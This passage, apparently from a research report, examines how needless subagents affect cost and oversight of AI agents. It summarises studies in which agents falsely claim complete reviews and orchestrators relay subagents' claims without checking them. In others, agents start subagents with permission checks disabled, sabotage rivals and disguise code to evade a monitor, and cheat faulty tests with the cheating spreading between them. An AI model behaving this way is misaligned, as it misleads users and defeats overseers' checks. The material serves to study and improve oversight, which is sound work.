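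All these remedies reduce over-delegation, but each can cause other mistakes:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Delegation that the model can recognise as needless | Too much or too little delegation, depending on the wording and the model |
| Hard limits | Runaway numbers of subagents | Too little delegation on tasks with many independent parts |
| Skills loaded on demand | Specialists whose main contribution is knowledge | The main agent skips a skill it needs, or its context fills up |
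| User permission | Spending the user didn't expect | Too little delegation when users don't know to ask, or approval without thought |

Written rules are the most flexible way to reduce excess delegation, but their effect is hard to predict. One short instruction made GPT-6.1 Sol much cheaper to run in Gu and Lin's experiment, while a prompt change made DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegate needlessly far more often in MS-Eval. Rules also add text that the model must process again at every step. Claude Code's prompt and tool descriptions take up about 12,800 tokens, and the delegation rules are only part of that. Park and colleagues found that, on 100 tasks, Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as very simple harnesses, with little difference in accuracy.

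A hard limit works even if the model ignores every instruction, but it restricts useful and useless subagents alike. Codex's default of six open agents would still allow three needless subagents for the crash. If the orchestrator assigned one subagent to each of the thirty contracts, the same limit would force it to work in five rounds. Finished subagents also count toward Codex's limit until the orchestrator closes them, so an orchestrator that doesn't close them could reach the limit and appear to under-delegate.

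Skills remove the handoff, but the main agent still needs judgment to recognise that a question about a delivery date calls for the shipping skill. Skills also don't provide a fresh context, so they can't replace a subagent that reads 150,000 tokens of contracts and returns a short table.

Asking permission lets the user control spending, which makes most sense when a mistake would be expensive. Claude Code's separate treatment of workflows and Garg's approval rule for large batches both follow this logic. A user who must approve every small search will probably stop reading the requests. If the agent may never suggest delegation, a user who doesn't know that subagents can read thirty contracts in parallel may wait much longer than necessary.

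The best default depends on how often each kind of task occurs. In the hypothetical figures from the first section, working alone on the contracts lowered the average score by 0.20, and delegating the crash lowered it by 0.15. For an agent that had to follow one policy for every task, never delegating would be better than always delegating if fewer than about 43% of its tasks resembled the contracts and the rest resembled the crash. This favours a default of rarely delegating in a coding product where most requests are small fixes. The opposite default could be reasonable in a research product where most searches are independent.

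## Do needless subagents make agents harder to oversee?

Besides adding to the bill, a needless subagent takes up the attention of whoever checks the agents' work. Oversight here means being able to find out what the agents did, correct it and establish who was responsible. An extra subagent can weaken oversight by adding records to read, putting another summary between the work and the user, making responsibility less clear, receiving its own permissions, and passing on errors or bad habits. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but none of the experiments below was designed to test needless subagents, so their results apply only indirectly.

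### More records to read

If a single agent fixes the three-file crash, the user can follow the work in one record. With three subagents there are four records, and to check the run properly the user has to compare each subagent's brief and report with those records. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* states that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks, because of copied context, messages between agents and summaries for handoffs. Token count is only a rough guide to reading time, since a reviewer can skip copied text.

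Subagents' records may also be hard to find. To work out which files the agents had read, Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' session records and add them to the main one, and each coding tool stored them differently. A user who reads only the main conversation would miss the subagents' records.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) borrows from management research the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. It argues that the right number for AI agents depends on the task and how much harm errors would do, but it doesn't estimate that number. It also warns that people asked to verify too many small steps will start approving them without real checks, which is what Garg expected to happen if people had to approve every spawn. Neither source measured how often this happens.

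### How unnoticed faults add up

Let p be the chance that a subagent's report contains a fault, and m the share of faults that a check misses. If the reports and checks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one fault goes unnoticed among n reports is

$$1-(1-pm)^n$$

Suppose one report in ten contains a fault and a check catches four faults in five. The chance of at least one unnoticed fault then depends on how many reports the reviewer has time to check:

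| Subagents | All reports checked | At most three checked | None checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% | 65% |
| 30 | 45% | 95% | 96% |

The formula assumes that p stays the same as the number of subagents grows. When subagents split work that one agent would otherwise have done, each has less to get wrong, so p may fall. A needless subagent takes little or no work from the others but adds a handoff and a report, so the formula fits needless subagents better than useful ones.

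Subagents may not act independently, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a code branch exactly the same name. In another, agents sharing a limited job queue flooded it with programs that made requests about 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

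If ten copies always failed together, the chance of at least one fault without checks would be 10% instead of 65%, but any fault would appear in all ten reports. The reports would agree, so comparing them would give false reassurance. A checker running on the same model might also miss a fault for the same reason the subagent made it. But Anthropic mostly observed similar choices rather than similar mistakes, and expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more. It is still unclear how strongly subagents' errors are correlated on ordinary work.

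### Summaries that hide what was done

The orchestrator usually sees only the subagents' reports, and the user may see only the orchestrator's summary of them. In MS-Eval, errors passed between agents accounted for more than half of the tasks lost when subagents were allowed. In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues measured a related problem, whether agents claim to have done more than they did.

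In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, a program used the records to check whether the main agent or any subagent had read at least one line of each file. If any file was unread, a judge model classified the final response as admitting the gap, omitting it, or falsely claiming a complete review, which the researchers call an explicit overclaim. They count both omissions and overclaims as misleading.

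When the prompt left the choice to the agent, the amount of delegation varied enormously:

| Model | Runs with subagents |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash | 74 of 100 each |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44 of 100 |
| Grok-4.6 | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 100 each |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 |

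Some of the zeros probably reflect the models' instructions rather than their judgment. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that Claude Code 2.1.219, the version they tested, instructed Opus 5 not to start subagents unless the user asked. Codex, which ran the GPT models, also normally starts subagents only when explicitly asked.

Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 each delegated in about half of their runs, so their runs with and without subagents can be compared. Their reviews were incomplete in 43 of the 105 runs with subagents and 85 of the 95 without. Agents explicitly overclaimed in 55.8% of the incomplete reviews with subagents and 74.1% of those without. The type of review could explain this difference, because the agents chose when to delegate and did so more often in some scenarios than in others. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that delegation makes agents more honest.

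The study's 1,200 paired runs are better evidence, because the experimenters, not the agents, decided whether to delegate:

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Explicit overclaims, all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading responses, all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Explicit overclaims, incomplete reviews only | 60.5% | 50.3% |
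| Misleading responses, incomplete reviews only | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Users got fewer misleading responses with subagents, because more of the reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, agents with subagents were less likely to say so. They disclosed this in 12 of 195 incomplete reviews, compared with 66 of 342 for single agents. The change came mostly from the Claude models, which gave misleading responses for 65% of their incomplete reviews without subagents and 88% with them. The GPT models' rate was already 95% without subagents.

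One possible explanation is that the orchestrator doesn't know what its subagents skipped. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." But the experiment didn't trace false claims to particular subagents. The reviews that were still incomplete when subagents were used may also have differed from the others, for example by missing only a few files.

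The subagents in this experiment also raised coverage and found more defects. A needless subagent might add another summary without improving the work, leaving the user with only the disadvantage. Testing this would require reviews small enough for a single agent to finish reliably.

Important facts can also fail to influence the result when an agent knows them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while decisive facts were known only to individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in each group discussed the choice and voted as equals, so an orchestrator that reads every report might do better.

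### Who is responsible for the result

Suppose a user's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the user can't reasonably be expected to audit the third agent, so it may become unclear who is accountable for a mistake. They propose that each agent remain accountable for the work it delegates. The second agent would check the third agent's work and sign a report on it, and the first would check both the second agent's own work and how well it checked the third.

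They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the user to renew its authority. In practice, a person or company would have to bear that liability.

Subagents can also help prevent mistakes by questioning their briefs. *How agents can delegate better* (Tomašev and Yadav, 2026) explains the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions a worker carries out without question. The idea comes from a 1938 management book by Chester Barnard. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current models will comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a whole chain of agents. They want a subagent to question a brief, or ask for a person, when the request is permitted but too ambiguous in context. For irreversible, high-stakes work,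 a failure should always stop the task or bring in a person.

Their paper argues for this design but doesn't test it or specify how ambiguous a brief must be. Sun and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since an instruction to check for authorization nearly eliminated forbidden actions.

There is also some experimental evidence that agents can make it harder to tell which agent did what. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same server program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested began to sabotage the other agents' work, and some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. This is an extreme case, because the agents had incompatible goals and no common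 orchestrator. The outcome also depended on the model, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

Authenticated delegation helps show who is responsible when agents deal with outside services. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a digital credential that lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with impersonation, where the agent acts as the user and the service can't tell the difference. A delegated access token identifies both the user and the agent, so an auditor can see which agent acted and for whom.

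*Overlaying Governance* (2026) extends this kind of authorization to chains in which agents delegate again, with rules that narrow access. These systems can show who authorized an action, but not whether the subagent was necessary or did its work properly.

### Permissions passed down

Orchestrators often let subagents open more files than they use, so even a needless subagent may have access to sensitive material. Tomašev and colleagues recommend least privilege at every step of a delegation chain. Least privilege reduces the damage each subagent could do, but every additional subagent is still another agent that someone could manipulate.

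When each subagent has its own limit, the combined limit can also grow with the number of subagents. If ten subagents may each spend $100, together they can spend $1,000. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) guards against this by checking each transaction against both an individual limit and a total limit, then issuing a credential that works only once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the one relevant measurement from actual use. Monitoring inside the company found that Mythos 5.1 very rarely started subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases and other workarounds together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task. But most completions probably don't start a subagent, so the share of subagents that ran without checks could be much higher than 0.01%.

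### Errors and habits that spread

A bad result can also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code specially for the test and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the test. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled as accepted.

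| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

These figures come from several experiments with different prompts, so small differences mean little. Vaid also ran tests that changed one detail at a time. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

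A larger team didn't cause cheating by itself. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. The wording of the instructions mattered more. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had seen no one else's work.

The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found the older Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models may not always resist cheating better than another's.

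Vaid's agents were teammates who could read each other's code, whereas subagents with separate contexts and files usually can't. A fresh context may also keep cheating from carrying over from one problem to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% after a cheat and 32% after an empty record. Cheating is therefore probably most likely to spread when subagents share a folder or the orchestrator passes one subagent's code to another. It is less clear how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary use, because Vaid planted it in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

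### When a subagent makes oversight easier

A narrow subagent can also make a system safer. A subagent that can only read contracts can't follow a hidden instruction to email confidential files, whereas a single agent that also handles the user's email could. A short record of one well-defined subtask may also be easier to check than the same work scattered through a long conversation.

Tomašev and colleagues build on this advantage with "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator keeps dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. But each division may add a handoff and a record, so they also propose a "complexity floor", below which an agent should do short, predictable, low-stakes work itself because specifying and checking a subtask would take more effort than the subtask is worth. The three-file crash would usually be below this floor. Anthropic's *Multi-agent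 coordination patterns* (2026) similarly recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

A separate checker can be worth the extra tokens and reading time. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the other agents. A checker can evidently catch errors made by agents that share its model, at least when the rule is explicit. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected code would have prevented this.

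Anthropic also found that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. Most orchestrators use subagents this way, so they may avoid some of the problems that arise among agents of equal standing.

### What an evaluation should record

An evaluation can measure most of these effects from the agents' records, if it keeps the subagents' records as well as the main one:

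| Effect on oversight | What to record |
|---|---|
| Amount to read | Number of records and amount of new text per task, compared with the single-agent baseline |
| Checking | Share of reports that the orchestrator checked against a source or a test before relying on them |
| Honesty | Whether the final answer matches the combined records and admits any gaps |
| Permissions | Tools that let each subagent change, delete or send something, and whether permission checks were on |
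| Responsibility | Share of changes that a reviewer can trace to one agent and one brief |
| Spread | How many other agents repeat a fault that the tester planted |

A tester shouldn't score the amount of text by itself, because an orchestrator could reduce it by requiring shorter reports that leave out problems. Useful checks also add text, so the tester should weigh the extra reading against the faults the checks catch.

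An evaluation can include oversight in the overall score by putting a dollar value on the reviewer's time. In the hypothetical figures from the first section, delegating the thirty contracts scored 0.20 higher than working alone, and a dollar was worth 0.05, so the advantage of delegating was worth $4. If the reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, delegation stops being worthwhile once it adds more than four minutes of checking. If the subagents' page references save the reviewer time, delegating becomes more worthwhile.

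Logs don't show how long a person takes to review a run, so a tester would have to time human reviewers. The tester could give them runs of the same task with the same planted fault, half from a single agent and half from an orchestrator with one needless subagent. The tester would compare how long reviewers took on each kind of run and how often they found the fault.
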